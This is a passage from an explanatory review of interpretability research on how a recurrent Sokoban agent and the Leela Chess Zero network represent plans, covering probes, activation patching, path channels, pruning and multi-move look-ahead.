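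In the causal test, the researchers tried to change the direction in which a box or the agent would leave its current square in situations from hard levels. They also tested probes for which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The average effect is the share of all attempted changes that the agent carried out. The best case is the share of situations in which at least one of the alternatives worked.

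| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because many alternative directions are bad. The network tended not to follow an edit that would push a box against a wall if the box later had to move away from that wall. If two of a box's three alternative directions would ruin the level, a network that followed only the harmless edit would score 33% on average and 100% in the best case.

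However, if each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work in about 87% of situations. The observed 82.5% is slightly lower, so the increase from the average to the best case does not by itself show that ruinous pushes explain the failures. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives about 20%, almost exactly the observed 20.7%. The averages are therefore more informative.

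An average of 49.3% is still high for this test, because an agent that responded to an edit by pushing the box in a random direction would choose the intended one at most about a quarter of the time. The size of the edit does not explain the effect either, since edits of equal or greater strength to the next box and the next target rarely had the intended result. A successful edit also has to influence several moves in a row, because the agent usually has to walk round to another side of the box before pushing it in a new direction.

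The effect did not always last. On a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box's direction for four steps and the agent followed. When they stopped, it switched to a shorter route, and they report that this happened in most cases where the imposed plan was poor. The network may have detected that the imposed route was bad. They also offer a simpler explanation, that they had edited only the current square and the activations for the other squares still held the old route. That could also explain why the agent would not push boxes against walls.

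### Why the two sets of figures differ

The two groups measured different things when they steered the agent's own path, so the gap between their success rates doesn't show that they disagree. Bush and colleagues succeeded in 90% to 99% of the handmade levels. They repeatedly edited a whole stretch of the board and checked whether the agent completed one of two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in 7.1% of attempts on hard levels. They edited one square at a time and tried to produce a particular change of direction, whether or not that change made sense.

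The levels also differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. On a hard level, the box routes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so editing only its path contradicts the rest of the plan. In the handmade levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so changing the path leaves the box routes intact. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar case on the small level where their agent first went right and then turned back to go left. Editing its direction on the first step was enough to make it keep to the chosen side. They conclude that the network prioritizes the box routes and uses the agent's direction as secondary guidance. Bush and colleagues had reached much the same view from the mistakes in the maps, which mostly concern how the agent walks when it is not pushing a box.

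The probe scores are not comparable either, although 87% and 86.4% are close. Bush and colleagues probed one layer at a time, using 32 numbers per square, and averaged five separate F1 scores computed over whole episodes. Taufeeque and colleagues used 192 numbers per square from all three layers, pooled the predictions into a single score, and left out the first five steps of every episode, when the plan is still forming. They also used harder levels and a network trained for eight times as long.

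Both groups have evidence of prediction and causal influence for the box routes, so these routes meet the definition of a causally represented plan. Their influence is limited on hard levels, where about half of the attempted changes failed. The agent's own path can also be read from the network, but on hard levels it has little independent influence, and most of its apparent importance probably comes from the box routes. These results don't show how the network arrives at a route or whether it compares alternatives, questions that later work on its weights examined.

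### AI researchers repeat the analysis

In October 2026, Du and Chung used the same question to test AI systems that do research (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). They gave a trained Sokoban agent to Station, a software environment in which several language models run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. The models had to find out whether such an agent forms internal plans and how the plans guide its behaviour, without web access or the original results.

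Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 points. Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs, including 99.1% of the points about probing and 60.5% of those about interventions. It did not recover the finding that the agent builds its routes from both ends, the boxes and the targets.

This adds little evidence about the Sokoban network. Du and Chung report how many findings matched the original but give no new probe scores or success rates for interventions. Some of the 11 points also describe the method, such as the use of a probe for single squares or of levels with a short and a long route, so a high score partly reflects repeating the same experiments. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The language models may also have been trained on the original paper, since it appeared in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs range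 from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung acknowledge this but say that asking the models directly did not produce most of the findings, and that a finding counted only if the models supported it with experiments.

Probing depends heavily on looking for the right thing. Two other AI research systems had at least as much time for experiments, but they recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings and almost nothing about how the plans form or what they cause. Du and Chung attribute this to unsuitable early choices of what to probe for.

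## How does the Sokoban network build its plan, and is that search?

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the network produces its box routes by examining the weights of the DRC(3,3) that their group had already probed. Weights are useful evidence because they stay the same on every level, while activations are specific to one position.

### Path channels

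Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by eye. In 20 channels, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will later push a box off that square in a particular direction. Ten others do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are called the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold only the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

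People labelling channels by eye can see what they hope to see, so the researchers also used linear regression to predict each channel's activations. For the box channels, predictions based on the current board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 for predictions based on the board alone. The channels clearly carry information about future moves, but a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of the remaining variation may come from routes that the network considered and dropped, which the regression could not capture.

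A single set of arrows can't represent pushes in different directions from the same square at different times. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box must be pushed right from a square before another is pushed down from it. The long-term "down" channel holds the second push, while the active short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, this inhibition ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel. The plan therefore contains some timing information, but two time ranges are not enough to put four boxes in order.

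### How a route grows

The layers that read the picture produce the first activations, which in a "push right" channel are on squares at or just to the right of a box and on squares just to the left of a target. The recurrent layers then extend these activations using kernels, the small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values around it. Some kernels copy an activation one square further in the channel's direction, extending a route forward from a box, while others copy it one square back, extending a route backward from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call both kinds plan extension kernels.

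In a simplified example with invented numbers, a row has seven squares, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The table shows one "push right" channel. The first marks are on squares 2 and 6. A push right from square 6 reaches the target. At each update, every square adds its two neighbours' old values to its own, up to a maximum of 1. Stop signals keep squares 1 and 7 at zero.

| Update | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
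|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After two updates, the segments have met on square 4, and the channel holds a complete route. In a variant of this example, square 4 is a wall, and we assume it takes the value −3 once a segment has reached the square next to it.

| Update | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 (wall) | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
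|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The same copying that built the two segments has erased them by carrying the negative value back along them. If a "push down" channel is also active on the box's square, the route can continue down from there.

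The real network has learned weights, gates and several channels for each direction. Because these channels are spread across the layers, a route can grow by several squares per move. Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route usually turns only where it can't continue straight.

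These kernels are the network's transition model, or at least part of it. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stop signals encode that it can't enter a wall. Unlike a conventional planner, the network treats each box separately and does not compute what the whole board would look like after a push.

The box routes also shape the agent's path. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it and step down, so one kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend a path from the agent to the box in the same way that the box channels extend theirs. Another group of channels picks out the step at the agent's current square and passes it to the output. When the agent or a box moves, the new picture cancels the mark for the completed step, so the plan gets shorter as the agent carries it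 out.

### Competition and pruning

When two routes leave the same box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other on the box's square, and small differences grow until only one channel is active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Both appeared at first, and within about two moves one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes remained active.

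Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network prunes a failed branch on a handmade 20-by-20 board. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. A negative value appeared at the second wall and spread back along the route to the junction, where it weakened the activation for going straight. The alternative direction took over, and by the ninth move this new branch had joined the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed branch and drew a route through the wall.

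They then repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when a plan's activation on a square fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. These results show that negative neighbours often cause the fall in activation, but not how often pruning helps the agent solve a level, because the test included only moments when something that looked like pruning had already happened.

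### Tests of the whole account

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should do badly when those channels can't keep information from earlier moves. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the values in a group of channels at every move with those that the network computes from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels then held only what one step of computation could provide.

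Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels in this way cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the gap.

The researchers also edited channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of their earlier probes.

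| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box directions | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent directions | 20.7% |

These are best-case scores because a situation counted as a success if any one alternative worked. The box channels scored higher than the box probe, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the probe was tested on harder levels. The agent channels scored much higher than the agent probe. Their score is still low, partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have little influence then.

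Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structures in four more networks, which they trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each, though it agreed only moderately with hand labels (an F1 score of 73.7%). All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and extension kernels, and most had the expected inhibition between directions. The algorithm is therefore not specific to one training run, but all five networks share the DRC(3,3) design and the same kind of training levels, so these results don't show whether other networks would learn it.

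The competition between directions developed early. Let *S* be the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, and *C* the average weight to the channels of other directions. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked

$$W = \frac{S - C}{|S| + |C|}$$

which rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million of the two billion training steps. This comes before the point, at around 70 million steps, by which most of the benefit of extra thinking time had appeared. The jump looks more sudden than the change in the weights, because *W* equals 1 whenever *S* is positive and *C* is negative, however small they are. Both weights continued to grow in size for the rest of training.

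### Larger boards

An algorithm made of local rules should also work on boards larger than those in training. The DRC's recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but its output stage accepts only the 10 by 10 grid it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced that stage with small linear probes that read the next action at each square and pool the results. On medium levels, the probes chose the same action as the original output stage 77.9% of the time.

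They then tested the network on levels from collections made for human players. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, and 38 of the 203 that were larger in only one. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. Size was not the only difficulty, because the network also failed more than half of the levels no larger than its training boards. The substitute output stage also makes mistakes, and the collections vary greatly in difficulty. The network solved 14 of the 19 larger levels in one easy collection and none of the 48 in a hard one.

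A simpler test uses zigzag levels, where the agent has to take boxes through a series of vertical lanes, so the route is long but straightforward. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. Extra thinking steps should have helped if the network only needed more time to extend the route.

The network can fail on large boards because a route's activation in the path channels weakens as it spreads, and the route stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the recurrent layers by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the level they had used to study pruning, which it had previously failed. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

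A rough calculation shows why the useful range is narrow. Suppose an activation keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, so that less than 4% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96% per square, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow as they spread, and a wrong route becomes hard to remove.

The repair supports the explanation that routes fade. It doesn't show that the extension kernels alone cause the problem, because the researchers scaled all the recurrent kernels in this group, and scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well. The larger factor also shows that the network needs to balance extending routes with pruning them, a balance that training had set for small boards.

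### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues argued from their probe maps that the agent performs something close to a parallel bidirectional search. The maps showed several routes growing at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They also changed as if the agent were evaluating its plans. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few internal passes later, the map showed a longer route that left the corridor free. In another level, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, and then one switched to a different target.

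They presented five examples of each kind of behaviour, on levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but did not measure how often each occurs. They also found that the network draws routes on boards with no agent. This fits the later account of the weights, since boxes and targets are enough to start a route, but it doesn't show that the network compares alternatives.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes that read single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the researchers saw no pattern in their output that matched the values of different routes. They suspect that the whole-board probe counts the squares the agent will step on, which nearly determines the remaining reward. They had seen one route replace another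 but had never found two routes at the same time, which is partly why they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

Later analysis of the network's weights overturned part of this reasoning. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both at once, and inhibition between directions selects one. The network therefore generates alternative partial plans and chooses between them. This meets the 2024 definition of search only if it chooses by predicted outcome.

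Taufeeque and colleagues now say that the strength of a path's activation works, in a sense, as a value. Obstacles lower it, the extension kernels pass it along the route, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. But their experiment shows how limited this value is. They placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When a third square was missing from the longer route, the network chose the shorter one.

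The network thus tends to select the route that reaches the target first and with the stronger activation. Routes grow at a steady speed, so this is usually the shorter one, which also tends to earn more reward because the agent loses 0.1 points per step. But the activation strength does not measure the route's length. It mostly reflects whether the route connects and how strongly, which is much narrower than a prediction of the reward the route will bring.

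A maze network from the same line of research shows that local spreading can find a path without comparing the value of different routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on 9 by 9 mazes with the correct path as the label. It appears to mark the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spread both marks until only the path remains. Its mazes have no loops, so each has only one path between the endpoints. The post still calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", though with a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network does more, because it can represent two workable routes and select one. But pruning alone doesn't prove that it searches in the stricter sense, since filling dead ends also removes failed paths.

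Taufeeque and colleagues have described the algorithm in different ways. The title of their 2025 version includes "learned search" and "value function". In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, they call the algorithm "bidirectional planning-like" and do not mention a value function. In their slides for the conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, then say they have found "sort of a value function" and a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether targets that start routes and obstacles that erase them amount to one.

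Published work shows that the network extends routes from both ends, abandons some that fail, and chooses among directions for a single box. There is no similar evidence that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch boxes, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save walking. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. Their notes describe one channel that seems to mark all possible paths to the targets and another that seems to hold alternative routes, but they report no test of whether the network ranks these alternatives.

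The examples from Bush and colleagues are hardest to explain here. A negative value at a wall can remove a route that runs into the wall. But the corridor route was open, and it failed because the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box. The two routes to one target were each possible alone, but not together. To reject such plans, the network has to account for how one box's route affects the rest of the level, and the known kernels do not show how it does this.

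## What look-ahead was found in Leela Chess Zero?

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Jenner and colleagues removed the search and tested the network alone for look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their experiments to longer lines of play and to positions with two good moves.

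Leela's training positions vary because they come from games it plays against itself, not from a level generator. The rules and the usual starting position are the same in every game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that the engine adds random noise to its search and sometimes plays a move other than the one it rates best, especially early in the game, so the games soon diverge. The training distribution therefore depends on how the engine plays. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz compared networks trained on more and less varied positions, so their results can't show how much the variety contributed to look-ahead.

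### One pass over 64 squares

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model splits text into small units called tokens, and Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. It stores 768 numbers for every square and updates them in each of its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million weights, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives about 95 million for the same network.

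Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight, which sets how much information the first square receives from the second. One head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for each board position. After the heads, a small network processes each square separately.

The output stage scores every legal move, then converts the scores into probabilities. It computes each score from the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one it lands on (the target). Information about a later move can raise a move's score only if it reaches one of these two squares.

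Unlike the DRC, this network has no memory and runs once per move, so extra thinking steps would change nothing and any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. The original network receives the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues trained their copy a little further to use only the current position, because altering one position is easier than altering a whole history, and found it as strong as the original.

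The network's input for each square lists all the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, regardless of what is on the board. This supplies some of the geometry of chess, so the network doesn't have to learn from scratch that d4 and h4 are a rook's move apart, though it must still learn when such a move is good. In a single pass, it solves 88.6% of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles.

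### A training target made by search

Leela's training games come from a network playing with MCTS. For each legal move *a* in a position, the search keeps the probability *P(a)* that the network gave the move, the number of visits *N(a)* so far, and the average predicted outcome *Q(a)* of the positions it has examined below the move. From each position in its tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

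$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where *c* grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Good moves collect most of the visits, and the visit counts at the current position become the training target:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}, \qquad L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

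Here *p(a)* is the probability the network gives move *a* in a single pass, and training adjusts the weights to reduce *L*. For example, if 450 of 600 visits went through one move, the network should learn to give that move a probability of 75%.

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search, so its training wasn't model-free reinforcement learning. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall process as strengthening a network with search and then training the network to reproduce the stronger play. Imitating a search also differs from playing well without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) calls the search's visit counts a noisy proxy for the move that a player without search should choose.

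The training target encourages look-ahead regardless of how varied the positions are, because it summarizes the results of an explicit search. But it contains visit counts only for the moves available now, not for the replies and later moves that the search examined. If the network represents those replies and later moves, it learned to do so because they helped it predict the first move.

### Choosing puzzles that call for calculation

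Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so White's move and Black's reply are two moves. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only response is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. White has no good reason to give up the knight without foreseeing the third move.

The example comes from Lichess, a chess website with a large public collection of puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning move and an annotated principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation had at least three moves and kept those that met three conditions:

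- A much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 weights, gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second removes puzzles the network fails to solve, because it may be looking ahead along some other line and the experimenter wouldn't know which one to look for. The third makes the line predictable enough that a probe might detect it.

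The results come from a selection of hard, forcing positions that Leela solves, so they are limited evidence about its play in general and don't measure how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

The filter also selects for sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. Nearly all the effects described below are weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles.

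### The importance of h4

To make the altered boards for activation patching, Jenner and colleagues added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved one other piece to an empty square. This gave a few hundred boards for a typical puzzle. They kept a board only if the full network's probability for the original best move fell below 10%. They rejected it if the weak network also gave that move a noticeably lower probability, or if the position became much better for the player, since the original move might then have become less likely only because a better one had appeared. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

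In the example, the altered square is h6, where a pawn would block a rook on h4 from attacking up the board. That matters a great deal for the third move, but a player who considers only the knight's move could easily overlook it.

They then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which for a probability *p* are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

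In the early layers, patching h6, where the two boards differ, had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook will land on the third move, and in the late layers from g6, the target of the knight's move. The same progression appears in the averages over all puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

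The comparison figure was the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is strict because it uses the most influential of about 61 squares in each puzzle. The third move's target still had more than three times that effect.

The squares of the opponent's reply were much less important. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much representation, or that erasing the opponent's best answer doesn't make the player's first move any worse.

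A network using a heuristic might also give h4 special importance, marking it as a good square for the rook without connecting it to the knight's move. The information at h4 is evidence of look-ahead only if it contributes to the choice of knight to g6.

### From the third move to the first

Jenner and colleagues searched for the connection by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often has a high attention weight from the first move's target square to the third move's target square, and in 29.8% of puzzles this weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the example, it lets information about the later move pass from h4 to g6, the square that helps determine the present move's score.

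They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Removing a single weight can change the move, even though the whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights.

In most puzzles, though, removing this weight had a smaller effect, so the information must also travel by other routes or matter less in those positions. However, in puzzles where the first two moves have different targets, removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one between the third move and the first.

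*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the main tests on 23,601 solved puzzles, using the original network with its game history, and found the same patterns. The extra training that Jenner and colleagues gave their copy of the network therefore doesn't explain the results.

### What the rook could do from h4

Useful look-ahead also requires predicting what a future move will achieve. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that follow the moves of one type of piece. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 do this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head, for instance, connects a square mostly with the others in its row and column.

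If the network uses these heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack, blocking them should reduce its performance. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's source square intact so that the network could still represent the move. In the example, this would mean cutting the rook heads' connections from h4 to every square except d4.

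The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, had little effect. The effect therefore depended on both the square and the piece, as expected if the network is working out the consequences of that particular move. The measurements come only from puzzles with more than three moves, where there is still something to work out after the third. The knight sacrifice illustrates the edit well but is too short to be included.

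These heads supply part of a transition model, because they relate a piece's position to the squares it could affect. They probably also serve simpler purposes, such as identifying which pieces are currently under attack. The experiment doesn't show whether the network represents the whole board as it would be after the pawn captures and the rook moves, or how it would do so.

Researchers can follow a route as the Sokoban network extends it from square to square, and can identify the weights that extend it, but they have no comparable account for Leela. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the exact algorithm and that many other heads probably take part. Leela's network also has an added component that adjusts every attention weight using information from the whole board, which makes it hard to explain why L12H12 connects h4 with g6 in one position and other squares in another. Monroe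 and colleagues, who studied newer networks with a similar component, also say that explaining how it supports planning will take deeper analysis.

### Reading the third move

The probe for the third move copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Let *h*ᵧ be the activations at a candidate square *y*, and *h*₁ those at the first move's target. The probe computes

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)^{\top}(V h_1) + c$$

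and predicts the square with the highest score as the target of the third move. *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns, and each reduces the 768 numbers for a square to 32. The constant *c* is the same for every square. In the example, the probe starts from g6 and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square, d4.

The target probe was right in 92% of test puzzles when it read the activations after layer 12, and in 15% when it read a copy of the network with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the probe can learn something from the layout of the board even when the network is untrained, but far less than it learns from the trained network's activations.

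This control doesn't rule out that the probe could infer the move from good descriptions of threats and weak squares learned in training, since a random network would lack these too. A stricter control would be a trained network that plays reasonable chess but fails these puzzles. The probe is also somewhat more powerful than a linear one, since it multiplies the activations of two squares. Its accuracy is therefore most convincing alongside the patching results, which show that the network uses information from the same square.

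The causal evidence also differs from that in Sokoban, where researchers wrote a different route into the network and the agent followed it. Jenner and colleagues replaced or removed information and found that the correct move became less likely. They didn't write a different third move into the activations to test whether the network would choose the first move that leads to it. Their results show that the network depends on information tied to the third move, but showing that it holds a causally represented plan in the full sense would require evidence that such an edit steers its choice.

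### Further moves and kinds of puzzle

Cruz found that the signals reach further ahead in some types of puzzle than in others. Cruz sorted the puzzles by numbering the target squares in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares.

For puzzles of five moves, patching the fifth move's target usually had a measurable effect on the choice of the first move. Its size depended largely on how the last three moves related to each other:

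| Example set | Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The same ordering holds for the third move in three-move puzzles and, less clearly, for the seventh move in longer ones. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances instead of a separate rule for each. L12H12 fits this view in set 11223, which contains two sacrifices in a row. There, the head carries information to the first move's target from the targets of both the third and fifth moves. Some sets are exceptions. In set 12334, the head mainly carries information to the first move from the third,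 although Cruz's hypothesis predicts the fifth.

Other heads are more important in other situations. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active when it doesn't. A third head, L13H3, plays a similar but smaller part. In sets 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect. This dependence on the type of puzzle could mean the network has one general method spread over many parts, or a collection of methods for common tactical patterns. Cruz says the experiments aren't enough to determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

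The seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, seems to be near the limit. Cruz collected 2,200 seven-move puzzles, using looser conditions because fewer were available. Patching the seventh move's target square usually had a small effect, and in set 1123456, a probe for that square did only slightly better than on a random network. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest detectable signal, not how far ahead the network reliably calculates.

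Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had no strong effect by itself. In set 12345, the opponent's second reply was harder to decode than the player's move after it. This is odd if the network computes the line one move at a time, since the later move should depend on the reply. The network may store the reply in a form that the probe decodes less well, or it may identify a promising later move before determining the opponent's reply.

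### Two good lines in one position

All the evidence so far concerns a single line of play. To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about the next two moves in both lines. One line had to be the principal variation, and its first and third moves could not share a target square with the first or third move of the other line. Cruz also excluded puzzles that end in checkmate, because the network treats those differently. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

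For the two lines, A and B, patching the target of B's first move made A's first move more likely, and patching the target of A's first move made B's first move more likely. This is expected, since those squares directly affect the scores of the two moves. Patching the target of B's third move also often made A's first move more likely. So within a single pass, the network has information about how both lines continue, and this information affects its choice between them.

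Because probabilities must add up to 100%, lowering only one move's score raises the probabilities of all the others. The probabilities would therefore shift in this way even if the network didn't weigh one line against the other. Suppose A and B each have 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching B's third move lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score unchanged, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. The raw scores of the two moves would show whether the network's rating of A had also changed.

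In these puzzles, L12H12 also carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between the lines. The network may therefore look ahead along two lines in parallel and combine them only when the output stage turns their scores into probabilities. It would still be choosing between alternatives by their continuations, but whether to call this search depends on whether each score reflects a predicted outcome. The experiments did not identify such a prediction for each line.

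Cruz found one sign of interaction between lines. In hand-built positions where two different first moves both led to checkmate, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. But there were only a few of these positions, Lichess's four million puzzles contained nothing like them, and in one of the hand-built positions the network played neither winning move.

The main result is also based on small samples. Cruz reports patching effects for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects vary between groups. In half to two-thirds of the puzzles, the network clearly preferred one of the two first moves.

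## Does Leela's look-ahead decide the move it plays?

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, so their results can't show what happens to look-ahead when the network plays a wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures in the same network, using puzzles that it gets wrong even though a readout from one of its earlier layers ranks the right move first.

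### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues read a move from a middle layer by running the network up to that layer, setting the later layers' contributions to zero, and passing the result to the normal output stage. This method, called the logit lens, requires no extra training, so the readout can't learn the solution by itself. But it shows what a truncated network would play, and the full network never chooses its move from a middle layer during a game.

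They then had the truncated networks play each other and rated them on the Elo scale, where a player rated 600 points higher scores about 97% against the weaker one. They number the layers from 0 to 14.

| Readout after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2268 |

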